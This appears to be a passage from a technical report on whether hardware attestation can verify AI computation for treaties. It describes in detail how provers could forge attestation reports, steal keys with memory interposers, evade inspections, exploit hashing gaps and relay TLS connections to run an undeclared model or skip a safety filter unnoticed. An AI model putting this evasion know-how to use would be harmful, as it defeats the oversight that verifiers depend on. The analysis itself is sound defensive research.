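| Battering RAM (Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP) | Under €50 | Interposer on DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory | Out of scope; integrity mode helps on newer Intel chips |
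| WireTap (Intel SGX) | Up to $1,000 | Interposer on DDR4 memory | Encrypted data that can reveal attestation keys | Out of scope; no CVE |
| TEE.fail (Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP) | Under $1,000 | Interposer on DDR5 memory | Intel's key for certifying attestation keys; signing keys in an AMD CVM | Out of scope; AMD plans no mitigation |

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement about the third memory attack, lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. Intel has also indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption engine with a microcode update, so existing machines will remain exposed.

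Future chips could encrypt memory so that the same data looks different each time it is written. Intel's SGX for personal computers did this, but it could protect only about 512 megabytes, whereas the server version supports up to a terabyte. Intel discontinued the older design, partly because it was slow. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix, and Chuang and colleagues say that combining the stronger encryption with large memories needs further research. AI servers need a lot of memory, so any loss of speed would affect them.

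### Valid reports for work that ran elsewhere

An attestation report identifies the chip whose key signed it, but not where the chip is or who has it. A prover with a copy of the key can therefore use a laptop to sign reports about a computation that ran on other hardware or never ran.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with a system close to what AI verification would use. The dstack toolkit runs applications inside TDX and can combine them with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential computing mode. The researchers forged the TDX evidence and presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

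A prover could do the same with model M, running a forbidden model on ordinary servers while its log entries about M passed every check on the report.

Without touching the attestation key, a prover could take the key that the approved program uses to sign its log. Chuang and colleagues carried out a similar attack on Secret Network, a private blockchain. They left the attestation system alone, read a private key directly from a node's enclave, and used it to get the network's master secret, which other researchers had already obtained in 2022. So even if a vendor put the attestation key completely out of reach, a prover could still give the verifier false log entries.

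A verifier can limit the damage from a stolen key by keeping a register of every chip. The prover could then not use one key to attest for a whole data centre, because the verifier would notice hundreds of processors' work attributed to a single chip. To lie about 100 servers, the prover would need keys from 100 registered processors. Extracting them takes labour, but the prover can move the same interposer from machine to machine, so the cost of equipment hardly grows.

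The low cost also weakens Petrie and Aarne's case for using current TEEs within one country. They thought an attack would take a major effort that a company would struggle to hide, but a few people can carry one out with second-hand equipment. The fear that one of those people would report it might still deter a company, but that deterrent comes mostly from the law and whistleblowers rather than the chip.

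Blockchain networks have faced this problem because many let anyone join with their own machine if it presents a valid attestation report. One system that Chuang and colleagues attacked, BuilderNet, handles millions of dollars a month and uses TDX to stop operators from exploiting advance knowledge of Ethereum transactions. A dishonest operator could extract its secrets and profit without detection. After the researchers disclosed TEE.fail, several such networks began to check that machines were in secure cloud data centres, or to accept only listed processors. These networks responded by choosing whom to trust with the hardware, but a verifier cannot make that choice when the prover owns it.

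### Guards, locations, cameras and seals

Intel advises people who rely on attestation to understand how well the machine is physically protected. It adds that owners can show which machines they control by identifying their platform certificates. When the owner is the prover, this has the same weakness as Sakurai's proposal to certify guarded buildings.

Guarding the building helps only if the guards answer to someone who would lose by the cheating. This might be the case when an AI developer rents from an independent cloud company, which would risk its other customers' trust by helping the developer cheat. The protection disappears if the developer owns the cloud company, and it is doubtful if a government wants the false report. Researchers at KU Leuven list state surveillance and maintenance staff among the ways an attacker might get to the motherboard.

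Proving where the machine is does not solve the problem either. Timing a chip's signed replies locates only its signing key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond puts the key no more than 100 kilometres away. But a prover with a copy of the key could keep it on a small computer at the declared site while the chip worked somewhere else. *Proof of Cloud* is about stronger assurance that a CVM runs in a particular data centre, but even a perfect version would leave the prover free to attach an interposer inside its own building.

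A list of approved processors has a similar gap. If the prover had a chip to itself for a week before the verifier registered it, the prover might already have copied the key. The verifier would have to track each processor from the factory, or at least take custody of it before the prover did.

Inspections by the verifier's own staff don't depend on the prover's guards, but they catch some attacks much more easily than others. A voltage attack that has to corrupt a comparison every time a program runs needs wires that stay in place. If a prover had wired 100 servers in a large data centre and inspectors opened 5% of all servers at random, they would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of finding at least one of the 100.

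Key theft is harder to catch through inspections because the prover can remove the device before inspectors arrive, and KU Leuven's researchers say that their attack leaves no trace. Suppose that copying a key took one day per server, and that inspectors made four unannounced visits a year and opened 5% of the servers each time. The chance that they would open a particular server on the day the device was attached would be 4 × 0.05 × 1/365, or about one in 1,800. A prover that copied the keys of 100 servers would escape notice about 95% of the time.

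Cameras could close this gap by watching the servers between visits, provided the verifier controls the cameras and treats any interruption in the footage as a possible theft. The main difficulty is routine maintenance, because a technician who fits an interposer while replacing a faulty memory module may look much the same on film as one who only replaces the module. The verifier could require its own staff to be present whenever anyone opens a server, or reject reports from an opened server until it has a new, registered processor. Either rule would be expensive in a data centre with thousands of machines.

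Tamper-evident seals would let the verifier find out afterwards whether anyone had opened a server. They work even when the prover employs the guards, as long as the prover cannot copy or repair the seals and the verifier applied them before the prover had a chance to extract the key. The seals must also cover the memory modules, where the cheapest attacks take place, because a seal around the processor alone would have revealed none of the three memory attacks.

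When the prover employs the guard, the useful measures are inspections, cameras and seals that the verifier runs itself. Preferably, the verifier would use all three and start before the prover takes delivery of the machine. These measures require much of the physical access that trusted hardware was supposed to make unnecessary. A verifier that already has people in the building could use some of that access to recompute a sample of the declared work.

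### What would settle the question

Among processors on sale today, physical possession is enough to defeat attestation on Intel's TDX and on AMD's Zen 3 and earlier. The evidence is thinner for AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5, because none of the researchers discussed here has extracted the attestation key from them by physical means. An independent team could try, given its own server, several months, and as much money as a state would spend. Vendors would need to give the same team any new chip whose memory encryption they claim can withstand an interposer.

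If the team failed to copy a key or change a protected result, a verifier could start to rely on reports from machines in the prover's buildings. If the team succeeded, a second trial could measure whether physical monitoring makes up for the weakness. The verifier would seal, register and film a group of servers in a working data centre, and the operator's technicians would try to copy keys from some of them during normal maintenance. The trial would count how many thefts the verifier noticed and how many honest repairs it mistook for thefts. If most thefts went unnoticed, verifiers would need either purpose-built hardware or evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's key.

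## Does the protection extend to AI accelerators and clusters?

The attacks on Intel's and AMD's TEEs target the host processor, but AI accelerators do most of the computation in training and running a large model. NVIDIA has offered confidential computing on its data-centre GPUs since the H100. None of the research discussed here has forged a GPU's own attestation report, but the GPU still depends on a CVM on the host to send it the right program. In a cluster, servers also exchange data over networks that the GPUs' protection doesn't cover.

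### How an NVIDIA GPU proves what it is

NVIDIA publishes few technical details of its design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues pieced it together in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) from patents, open-source drivers and messages they intercepted on a server with H100 GPUs.

During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a unique identity key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, a small security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware before letting it run. The GPU then combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive its attestation key, so altered firmware would produce a different key. Shen and Qin recommended something similar for AMD's processors.

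Next, the GPU and the driver inside the CVM agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The GPU can't read the CVM's private memory directly, so each side encrypts or signs what it sends and leaves it in unprotected memory for the other to collect.

A firewall in the GPU also blocks the host from accessing the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers. When Gu and colleagues read every register address, 7.94% returned a non-zero value with confidential mode off, compared with 0.02% with it on. That 0.02% is about a thousand addresses, and the researchers want NVIDIA to explain what those registers do.

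Finally, software in the CVM requests the GPU's attestation report, a signed set of measurements of its firmware and settings. The software checks the certificates, uses NVIDIA's online service to check for revocations, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. NVIDIA also runs a remote service that checks the GPU's report together with the CPU's. In a 2026 article on the speed of confidential inference, NVIDIA says that attestation typically happens once, at start-up.

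Commercial customers use the attestation result to decide whether to release a secret. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which a model's owner keeps the weights encrypted and releases the key only after the machine passes attestation. An operator whose machine fails can't run the model. In compute verification, the verifier can't compel attestation by withholding a key, because the prover already has the weights and can run them on a machine it never attests.

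Gu and colleagues also examined six routes that data takes between the CVM and the GPU. On the route for management commands, the GPU and driver encrypt the commands but not the pointers that show which one comes next. A hostile host might change these pointers to repeat, reorder or drop commands, which the researchers regard as a risk of partial integrity loss. They couldn't rate the most important route, which carries model weights, data and programs, because it runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source software for computing on GPUs.

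### Why a broken CPU TEE undermines the GPU

The GPU's attestation report shows that the chip is genuine, runs approved firmware and is in confidential mode. It doesn't identify the AI model, because the confidential virtual machine (CVM) sends the weights and programs to the GPU later. A verifier therefore has to learn from the CVM what it sent.

TEE.fail exploited this dependence by pairing forged TDX evidence with an NVIDIA report from another computer. Software attacks that forge an AMD CVM's report could have a similar effect. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the CVM effectively undermines the integrity of GPU confidential computing.

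The GPU may be harder to attack physically than its host. An attacker can fit an interposer to the server's memory modules, but the H100's memory sits inside the GPU's package. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the package, and argue that these would be difficult and would probably destroy the chip. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt this memory but its successor, the B100, does. Memory encryption on the GPU would not stop an attacker from forging the host's attestation report.

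### Two other ways to protect an accelerator

An accelerator that attests to its own workload could avoid depending on a TEE on the host. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes experimental security extensions that Microsoft and the chip company Graphcore built into Graphcore's GC200 accelerator, which don't require a host TEE.

Their threat model is much closer to a verifier's than Intel's and AMD's are. They assume the attacker controls all the host's software, has physical access to the host, and can tamper with anything that passes between the host and the accelerator. They even assume the attacker controls manufacturing and assembly once the chip's design is finished. But they trust the inside of the chip packages and leave most physical probing of the accelerator out of scope.

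Graphcore's compiler decides in advance where every calculation happens and when data moves, so the finished program file defines the whole computation. On a GPU, the host's software makes many of these decisions while the program runs, so a verifier has to trust that software to some extent. Parties who distrust each other can review the Graphcore training script, compile it separately and confirm that they all get the same files. A verifier could do the same and then look for those files in the accelerator's attestation report.

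Vaswani and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 5% on standard training tasks, but their prototype had two physical weaknesses: its keys were held in a separate chip on the board, and the links between accelerators were unencrypted. They believed later versions could fix both, but said a product would need significant further work. The accelerator had only about 900 megabytes of memory of its own, compared with 80 gigabytes on each of the H100s that Gu and colleagues used.

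The other option is the "bridging" approach that Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes, which attaches an accelerator to the CPU's TEE as an extension of it. The accelerator needs no confidential computing features, so the approach could in principle cover many chips that data centres already own. But all the evidence would then come from the CPU, the part that researchers have repeatedly broken, so a verifier would depend even more on the host. The paper covers only inference and excludes the security of links between accelerators.

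### From one GPU to a training cluster

NVIDIA's protection at first covered only single GPUs. Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s but could use only one in confidential mode. Later software let a confidential virtual machine use several H100s together, but left NVLink, the fast direct connection between them, unencrypted to preserve speed. Someone who tapped those links could read or alter the data.

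The newer HGX B200 and B300 servers encrypt NVLink, and NVIDIA says they support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs. Claims that NVIDIA's confidential mode works with only one GPU are therefore out of date, at least for these servers. NVIDIA's larger systems may have a different limit.

A training run on 20,000 GPUs would use 2,500 eight-GPU servers. During training, the servers constantly combine their model updates over an ordinary network. NVIDIA's architecture for confidential containers does not protect network connections between applications, so applications must set up their own secure channels. Encrypting the traffic is well understood, but doing it fast enough is difficult.

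*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which large clusters normally use to let a network card read and write GPU memory without involving the CPU. Data sent between servers must instead go from the GPU to its host, then to the other host, and then to the other GPU. On the server tested, the encrypted connection between a GPU and its host carried about 10 gigabytes a second, while a joint exchange over encrypted NVLink reached 156.

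Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the effect on a cluster, but a simple calculation suggests it could be large. If each GPU had to send 50 gigabytes to other servers at every training step, the transfer to its host alone would take five seconds. In their test on one server, an entire training step took about 16 seconds. Software could hide some of the delay by transferring data while the GPUs calculate, and engineers could reduce the amount of data the GPUs need to send.

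A standard called TDISP should eventually remove the detour by letting GPUs and network cards exchange data directly inside the protected boundary. It needs support from the processor, the GPU, the network card and their drivers. Initial support for some of the underlying functions was added to the Linux kernel in February 2026, but the complete path was not available on Asad and Grunseid's system.

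Even with fast, encrypted links, a prover that controlled a single CVM could corrupt the whole cluster's model by sending false updates, which the other servers would mix in. The other 2,499 servers could all be running the approved software, with valid attestation reports, and still produce a model that the declared data and code would not have produced.

### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid compared confidential and ordinary computing on one server with eight B200s. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, although they report some large slowdowns. NVIDIA ran its own inference tests on an HGX B300.

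| Task | Hardware | Cost of confidential mode | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference with unmodified software | One B200 | 34–39% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference with tuned software | One B200 | Typically under 1% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, long answers | Eight B200s | About 3% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, short answers | Eight B200s | About 14% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
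| Inference at various loads | HGX B300 | 1.0–7.5% less output | NVIDIA |
| Training, 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit arithmetic | Eight B200s | 13% more time | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same model, 8-bit arithmetic | Eight B200s | 24% more time | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | Eight B200s | 11% more time | Asad and Grunseid |

In confidential mode, the GPU's calculations run at almost full speed, but each command from the host takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, a language model needed about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which adds about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that originally took 4.5 milliseconds. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands and having the GPU replay it as one.

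Encrypting the links between GPUs is the other main source of slowdown, and software can't remove it. Encryption cut the speed of direct transfers over NVLink by 11% to 18%. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire slowdown in training to this encryption, because training involves so much communication between GPUs. At the rate they measured for 16-bit training, a run that normally takes 100 days would take about 113, not counting any delay between servers.

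A company under a legal obligation would probably tolerate that overhead, but few would accept it voluntarily for a frontier training run. Confidential inference has much less overhead and has paying customers. To prevent leaks, confidential mode also disables detailed profiling of the GPU's work, which could interfere with using performance counters to measure how much a chip is used.

### Rowhammer on workstation cards

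Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, also works on some GPUs. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the attack on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and showed that the flipped bits can make AI models less accurate.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) then aimed the bit flips at the same card's address-translation tables. An ordinary user's program could then take control of the GPU's entire memory, and from there gain full administrator rights on the host. In one experiment, changing a single instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library cut a model's accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. The researchers ran the attack with the card's error correction switched off, which they found was the default at two cloud companies.

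NVIDIA recommends turning on error correction, which stores extra bits alongside the data but can fail when several bits flip. In a simplified version, the memory stores each bit as four copies, so a 0 becomes 0000. After one flip it reads 0001, and the memory restores the 0 by majority vote. After two flips it reads 0011, a tie, so the memory detects an error it can't correct. After three flips it reads 0111, and the majority vote changes it to 1111, silently turning the 0 into a 1.

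NVIDIA's actual error-correcting code is more efficient but has the same limits, and *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed how to exceed them. On the A6000, GPUHammer had produced 16 bit flips per gigabyte and GPUBreach 45. GPUThor accessed the memory cells next to its targets much more intensively and produced 114,488 on the A6000 and 377,552 on an A5000.

With error correction on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour. Programs could keep using the corrupted data for up to 10 milliseconds after the GPU detected the error, long enough for the attacker to take over the host if one common memory safeguard was off. A triple bit flip that the GPU failed to detect let the attacker take over the host even with the safeguard on. The attack took about four days to prepare and under two minutes to carry out.

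These results don't carry over directly to the chips that train frontier models. Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use HBM, a different kind of memory. GPUHammer found no bit flips on an A100 and GPUThor found none on an A30, both of which use HBM. Neither paper reported tests on an H100 or a data-centre Blackwell chip. GPUThor also failed on several newer cards with GDDR memory.

But the failures don't prove that HBM is safe. The A100 and H100 have error correction inside the memory chips, which can hide single flips from researchers. *GPUBreach* notes that NVIDIA's security notice suggests the H100's generation and Blackwell may be affected. On the A6000, the number of flips rose about 7,000-fold in a little over a year because researchers improved the attack, so a low or zero count on other cards may reflect a weak attack more than resistant memory.

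Rowhammer would still be awkward for a prover to use. The attacker has to run a program on the GPU, and in confidential mode the whole GPU is assigned to one CVM. The prover would have to hide the hammering code in software that the verifier had approved, or break into the CVM. A prover that had broken into the CVM could already send the GPU any work it liked without Rowhammer. Hidden code is the more realistic danger, because it could change the approved program after the launch measurement.

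### Voltage and frequency faults

GPUs also let software adjust their voltage and clock speed. *Lightning* (2021) found that commands from the host could push an NVIDIA GPU's voltage very low, and used this to cause errors in neural networks. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes another such attack, called "overdrive", and concludes that GPU power management lacked safeguards. Neither attack was tested on a GPU in confidential mode. A prover controls the server's power supply and management software, so these attacks deserve a direct test in that mode.

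Random errors in a model's arithmetic would not help a prover much, because a prover wants a capable model and a false record of how it was made. *Faults That Fortify* (2026), a study of how lower voltage affects image-recognition models, reports that mild undervolting mostly adds small errors to calculations, while stronger undervolting makes training less stable and less accurate. A prover would do better to disturb the GPU's security processors while they check firmware or sign reports, much as researchers at TU Berlin did to AMD's security processor. If the fault exposed the GPU's fused key, the prover could forge GPU reports as well as CPU reports.

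### What would settle the question

A public trial of confidential training on about 1,000 GPUs would show whether the protection works at a useful scale. The trial should encrypt every link between servers, attest every host and GPU, and compare the training time with that of an ordinary run. A slowdown near the 13% measured on one server would make attested training a realistic requirement for a treaty. If communication between servers made training several times slower, verifiers would have to use GPU attestation mainly for inference, and either wait for TDISP hardware or find other evidence about training.

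Each server's security needs a separate test. NVIDIA could give an independent team the source code of the parts of CUDA that handle confidential data, several H100 and Blackwell servers, and full control of the hosts. The team would try to make the GPUs run an undeclared model while all the evidence matched an approved model. It should also try Rowhammer on HBM and voltage faults on the security processors.

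If the team succeeded only by first breaking the CVM, the best remedy would be to have the GPU measure and sign the programs and weights it receives, which Graphcore's design is a step towards. If the team extracted a GPU's attestation key, that remedy would fail too, because the prover could sign those measurements itself. If the team failed even with a forged CVM report, GPU attestation would be more useful than the evidence so far suggests, and verifiers could tolerate weaker security in the host processor.

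## Can attestation establish which workload ran?

Even if vendors fixed every flaw described so far and nobody could forge a report, a valid report would prove only that a genuine chip had loaded software with a particular measurement. To establish that model M produced output Y, the measurement must also cover everything that affects the output, and the verifier must know what the measured software does and whether the machine it checked is the one it is dealing with.

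### Two services with the same measurement

Gloria Z calls the first of these requirements measurement completeness and thinks gaps in coverage are perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail.

In the model M example, suppose the data centre's owner starts two CVMs from the same approved image. They load the same firmware, kernel and program, so the processor calculates the same measurement for both. Each program then reads a settings file that the host supplies. One file configures the program to load M and pass every prompt through a safety filter, while the other configures it to load a different model with the filter off. Both CVMs pass the verifier's measurement check, although their users get different answers. A software library that the program loads from outside the measured image could have the same effect.

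WhatsApp's Private Processing had gaps of this kind. The service uses CVMs and NVIDIA GPUs to summarise users' messages without letting its owner, Meta, read them. Before launch, Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to review it. Six consultants spent February 2025 on the work, with full access to the source code, and assumed that attackers might be Meta staff with physical access to the servers. Their report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), lists 28 issues, including eight high-severity ones.

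Two of those eight were gaps in the measurement. The host gave each CVM a disk with configuration files, and the CVM used one file to set environment variables, which are settings passed to a program. Some of these variables can make a program load extra code. Anyone who controlled the host could have run their own code inside the CVM while users' apps still received the correct measurement. The other gap involved the tables that describe a machine's hardware, which Takekoshi and colleagues had also exploited. A hostile host could use these tables to define fake devices with access to the CVM's memory.

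Meta fixed both problems. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the service now rejects dangerous variables, and any change to the hardware tables changes the measurement. Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues before the launch, partly resolved four and deliberately left eight less serious ones unfixed. Trail of Bits regards the issues as implementation mistakes rather than flaws in the idea of a TEE, and expects other companies to repeat them.

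This is fairly good news for the commercial approach, since a small team found serious gaps within a month and Meta could close them. But Meta wanted the auditors to succeed. A prover that wrote its own software could leave a similar gap on purpose, and reviewers who found it would struggle to prove that it was deliberate.

### What a hash of the weights has to cover

The program that loads M has to hash the weights itself, and it can do this too early. Operators often quantise a model, rounding its weights to fewer digits to save memory. A program might hash the original file and quantise the weights afterwards, so every version of M would have the same hash in the log. If the program also reads the quantised model's scale factors from a second file that it doesn't hash, someone could switch off part of the model by setting some of those factors to zero, without changing the logged hash.

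The host also controls the disk, so if the program hashes a file and later reads it again, the host can swap the file in between. The program should therefore copy the weights into protected memory, then hash that copy and use it. Hashing the final, quantised weights is safest, but the verifier then needs an approved hash for each quantised version of M.

A hash can also cover too little. A model's weights are arranged in tables, and the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 can fill a two-by-two table row by row or column by column. Multiplying the first table by the input (1, 0) gives (1, 3), while the second gives (1, 2). A hash of only the list of numbers is the same for both tables. Gloria Z notes that a developer might leave the arrangement out of the hash to hide the model's architecture.

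Rearranging the numbers at random would only ruin the model, but a prover could exploit file names much more easily. WhatsApp's service hashed each file in a folder of weights or prompts, put the results in alphabetical order of the file names, and hashed them together. The names themselves were not part of the hash. Suppose that a folder contains model M in a file called "model" and a forbidden model N in a file called "spare". Its hash is

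H( H(M), H(N) )

A second folder contains M under the name "backup" and N under the name "model". M's filename still comes first alphabetically, so the hash is the same, but a program that loads the file called "model" now runs N.

Hess and colleagues rated this issue as low severity, and Meta left it unresolved, answering that these files cannot contain code that runs unmeasured and that its internal reviews and access controls make the attack harder. That answer is reasonable for a service that has to keep messages private, but a verifier of AI compute would have to insist on a fix, because it is trying to detect whether one model has been replaced with another. A simple fix is for the developer to pack the folder into a single archive that includes the file names, and hash the archive.

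### Changes after the launch

A server may run for months after its launch. If someone exploits a bug in the CVM's kernel in that time, they can replace programs or change settings without affecting the measurement. Gloria Z adds that including a program in the image does not guarantee that it will run.

Some designs deal with this by measuring a small program that decides what happens next. In Tinfoil's service, the launch measurement covers a configuration file and a start-up program. The start-up program enforces the file's requirements, collects the GPUs' attestation reports and adds the results to the CVM's signed report. A verifier that has read the start-up program can work out what it must have allowed. Meta has adopted a similar check. The audit found that WhatsApp's GPU machines did not verify NVIDIA's attestation, but Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated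 in October 2026, describes a CVM that checks the GPU's report as it starts and shuts down if the check fails.

Another method uses a register that software can add to but cannot erase while the machine is running. The system updates the register by hashing its old value together with each new item, much as AMD's security processor builds the launch measurement page by page. The CVM gives the verifier a list of everything it loaded, and the verifier repeats the calculation to check whether the list produces the register's final value. Intel TDX has registers like this. For AMD's processors, Hess and colleagues recommended a virtual version, maintained by a small program that runs inside the CVM with more privilege than the operating system.

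An attacker who takes over the kernel cannot remove earlier entries from the register, but can prevent new ones from being added. Some attacks change only the contents of memory and load no file, so they leave nothing to record. Designers of private AI services therefore try to remove everything the CVM doesn't need, such as tools for logging in remotely and installing software. A verifier could also require the prover to restart each CVM from the approved image every day, which would limit how long a successful attack lasted unless the attacker could repeat it.

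### Checking one machine and talking to another

A verifier or user normally reaches a CVM over a network using TLS, the protocol that secures most web connections. The server usually proves its name with a certificate. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard called TLS-a, both of which replace this certificate with attestation evidence. The client then learns which software the server is running but no longer knows whose server it is.

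This allows a diversion attack, in which someone on the network redirects the connection to a different server. IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) explains that the attacker needs the attestation key of only one machine, anywhere in the world. Hess and colleagues note that keys extracted from AMD processors are freely available online, and that AMD still issues certificates for those chips. WhatsApp's app did not check which chip had signed a report, so it would have accepted a report signed with one of these keys. Meta now publishes a list of its approved machines in an external log.

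Sardar (2025) points out that diversion can also happen within one data centre. This case matters more to a verifier, because a certificate with the operator's name would not help if the operator owned both machines.

In a relay attack, the attacker has stolen the temporary key that a genuine CVM uses for its TLS connections and doesn't need an attestation key. The client connects to the attacker's machine, which passes the client's nonce to the genuine CVM, forwards the genuine report it gets back, and uses the stolen key to complete the connection. The client has then checked the genuine CVM but connected to the attacker's machine. Some press coverage, such as SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, treats relay and diversion as the same attack, but they need different fixes.

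To prevent relays, designers put something from the connection into the report's free field. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven ways of doing this, using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. The document is a work in progress rather than an adopted standard, but the ESORICS security conference accepted the underlying paper.

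| What the report contains | Where designers used it |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | WhatsApp's service, after the audit |
| A separate attestation nonce | No system named |
| An "early exporter", a value derived at the start of the connection | No system named |
| The server's public key | No system named |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No system named |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, an industry consortium's project and Meta's updated design |
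| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | An internet standards proposal that its authors withdrew in July 2026 |

None of the seven prevented relay attacks. According to Sardar and colleagues, the report needs to depend on a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. A relay involves two connections, each with its own secret. If the client and the attacker's machine share the secret 41, and the attacker's machine and the genuine CVM share 97, a report tied to 97 would fail the client's check. Tying the report to a nonce or public key doesn't prevent relays, because the attacker can pass either one on.

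The flaw's entry in the public catalogue, CVE-2026-33697, covers versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing platform, and rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* says that the attacker must first extract the TLS key, through physical access or an advanced software attack. Sardar and colleagues add that the key might be guessable if the CVM's random numbers are poor, and mention Zen 5 processors that could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. In AI verification, a prover that wrote the program could get the key more easily by hiding code in it that leaks the key.

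The main repair is to finish setting up the connection before attesting to a value derived from its shared secret. Trail of Bits recommends such a scheme, and Privasys, another affected company, switched to attestation after connection in September 2026. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Cocos AI's developers, Oina and Miladinovic, say they now tie the report to the TLS session itself. Sardar and colleagues doubt that any check made during set-up can fully protect the data sent afterwards, and in September they still considered Contrast and Meta's service vulnerable. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a repair for existing software that attests to where the server's current TLS key material came from and holds back outgoing data until that check succeeds.

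Sakurai considers the weakness less serious and treats a report that includes the server's certificate as robust. On that view, certifying which machines are in guarded buildings would also stop relay attacks. The disagreement is largely about whether an attacker can get the TLS key, and a verifier should assume the prover can.

A relay would not undermine the log entry about M, because the program put a hash of the entry and the verifier's nonce into the report. Relays become a danger when a server attests once and then sends thousands of entries over the same connection. The server could avoid this with little overhead by hashing each batch of entries together and requesting one report per batch. Relays and diversions would remain a problem for rules that protect users. A verifier might confirm that the approved service exists and filters every prompt, while the prover sends some users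 to a different service.

### Reading the code behind the measurement

A verifier still has to connect the measurement to code that someone has read, by rebuilding the software from its source and comparing the result with the measurement. The developer has to fix the version of every compiler, library and script to make the build reproducible.

WhatsApp's service did not have reproducible builds. A developer compiled its bootloader by hand, and the system fetched the file from internal storage. Hess and colleagues imagine an engineer replacing the bootloader with a version that compares only the first four bytes of a 32-byte hash. Finding a malicious file whose hash matches those four bytes takes about 2^32 (roughly four billion) attempts, which is easy for a computer. The altered bootloader would pass ordinary tests, and Meta would publish its measurement as approved.

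Meta responded by building the software automatically and recording where each part came from, and says it is working towards reproducible builds. Gloria Z describes a common alternative: an outside service such as GitHub Actions compiles the code and signs a statement about it. The verifier must then trust that service. If the prover runs the build system itself, the build records are just another claim by the prover.

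A transparency log helps with a different problem, which is that a company could secretly run another version for some users. The log is a public list of approved measurements, and the company can add entries but can't remove them. WhatsApp's app refuses to connect to software that isn't on the list, which the internet company Cloudflare maintains, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a second audit of the service. Such a log would show a verifier which programs need review. However, Hess and colleagues found that the app also accepted entries from test logs that nobody monitored, and that entries never expired, so an old version with a known flaw would still have passed. Meta fixed both problems.

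WhatsApp's log is designed to provide only "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code to run as long as someone is likely to discover it later. The prospect of discovery may deter a company with a reputation to protect. Eventual transparency gives less assurance under a treaty, because a state that used hidden code to train a forbidden model would still have the model after the discovery.

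Finally, someone has to judge whether the code obeys the rule. If the rule permits only inference, reviewers must make sure that the program can't update the weights or run new code it receives later. They must repeat the review whenever the developer changes the software.

Developers will resist showing all of this to outsiders, especially to a rival state. Keeping the weights secret harms the review relatively little, because the weights are numbers that the program multiplies, and their hash commits the developer to them. Reviewers must still check that the weights' file format cannot hide executable code, as the format in WhatsApp's service could until Meta changed how it loaded the files. The software is harder to keep secret during a review, and Gloria Z doubts that reviewers can judge it if they see only part of it.

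Meta's compromise is to publish the compiled software and show the contents of the weight files only to contracted reviewers under confidentiality agreements. Developers may also need audits for their own protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND recommendation that, for models at serious risk of theft by states, the code inside the TEE be specified in advance, audited and signed. But an auditor the developer chooses will not satisfy a rival government.

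Dividing the software would help. The developer could publish a small program that hashes the weights, filters the prompts and writes the log, and have it run the secret inference engine in a compartment that can exchange data only through that program. Reviewers could then study the small program closely. They still couldn't be sure that the secret engine had used M's weights to produce Y, but the verifier could test this by recomputing a sample of outputs.

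### What would settle the question

An independent team could test a service whose developer believes its measurements are complete. The team would control the host, the settings files and the network, and would try to make the service run another model or skip its filter without changing the evidence. Given the WhatsApp audit, some of the first attempts would probably succeed. The trial would be most useful for showing whether the team still finds new gaps after the developer has fixed those from the first few rounds.

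A second trial would test the reviewers. An organiser would hide a dozen rule violations, such as a way to switch off logging, in a real inference system. One group of reviewers would get the source code and another only the compiled software. Both would have a few weeks, which is as long as a frequently updated product allows. Two laboratories in rival countries would also try to rebuild the software and compare their measurements.

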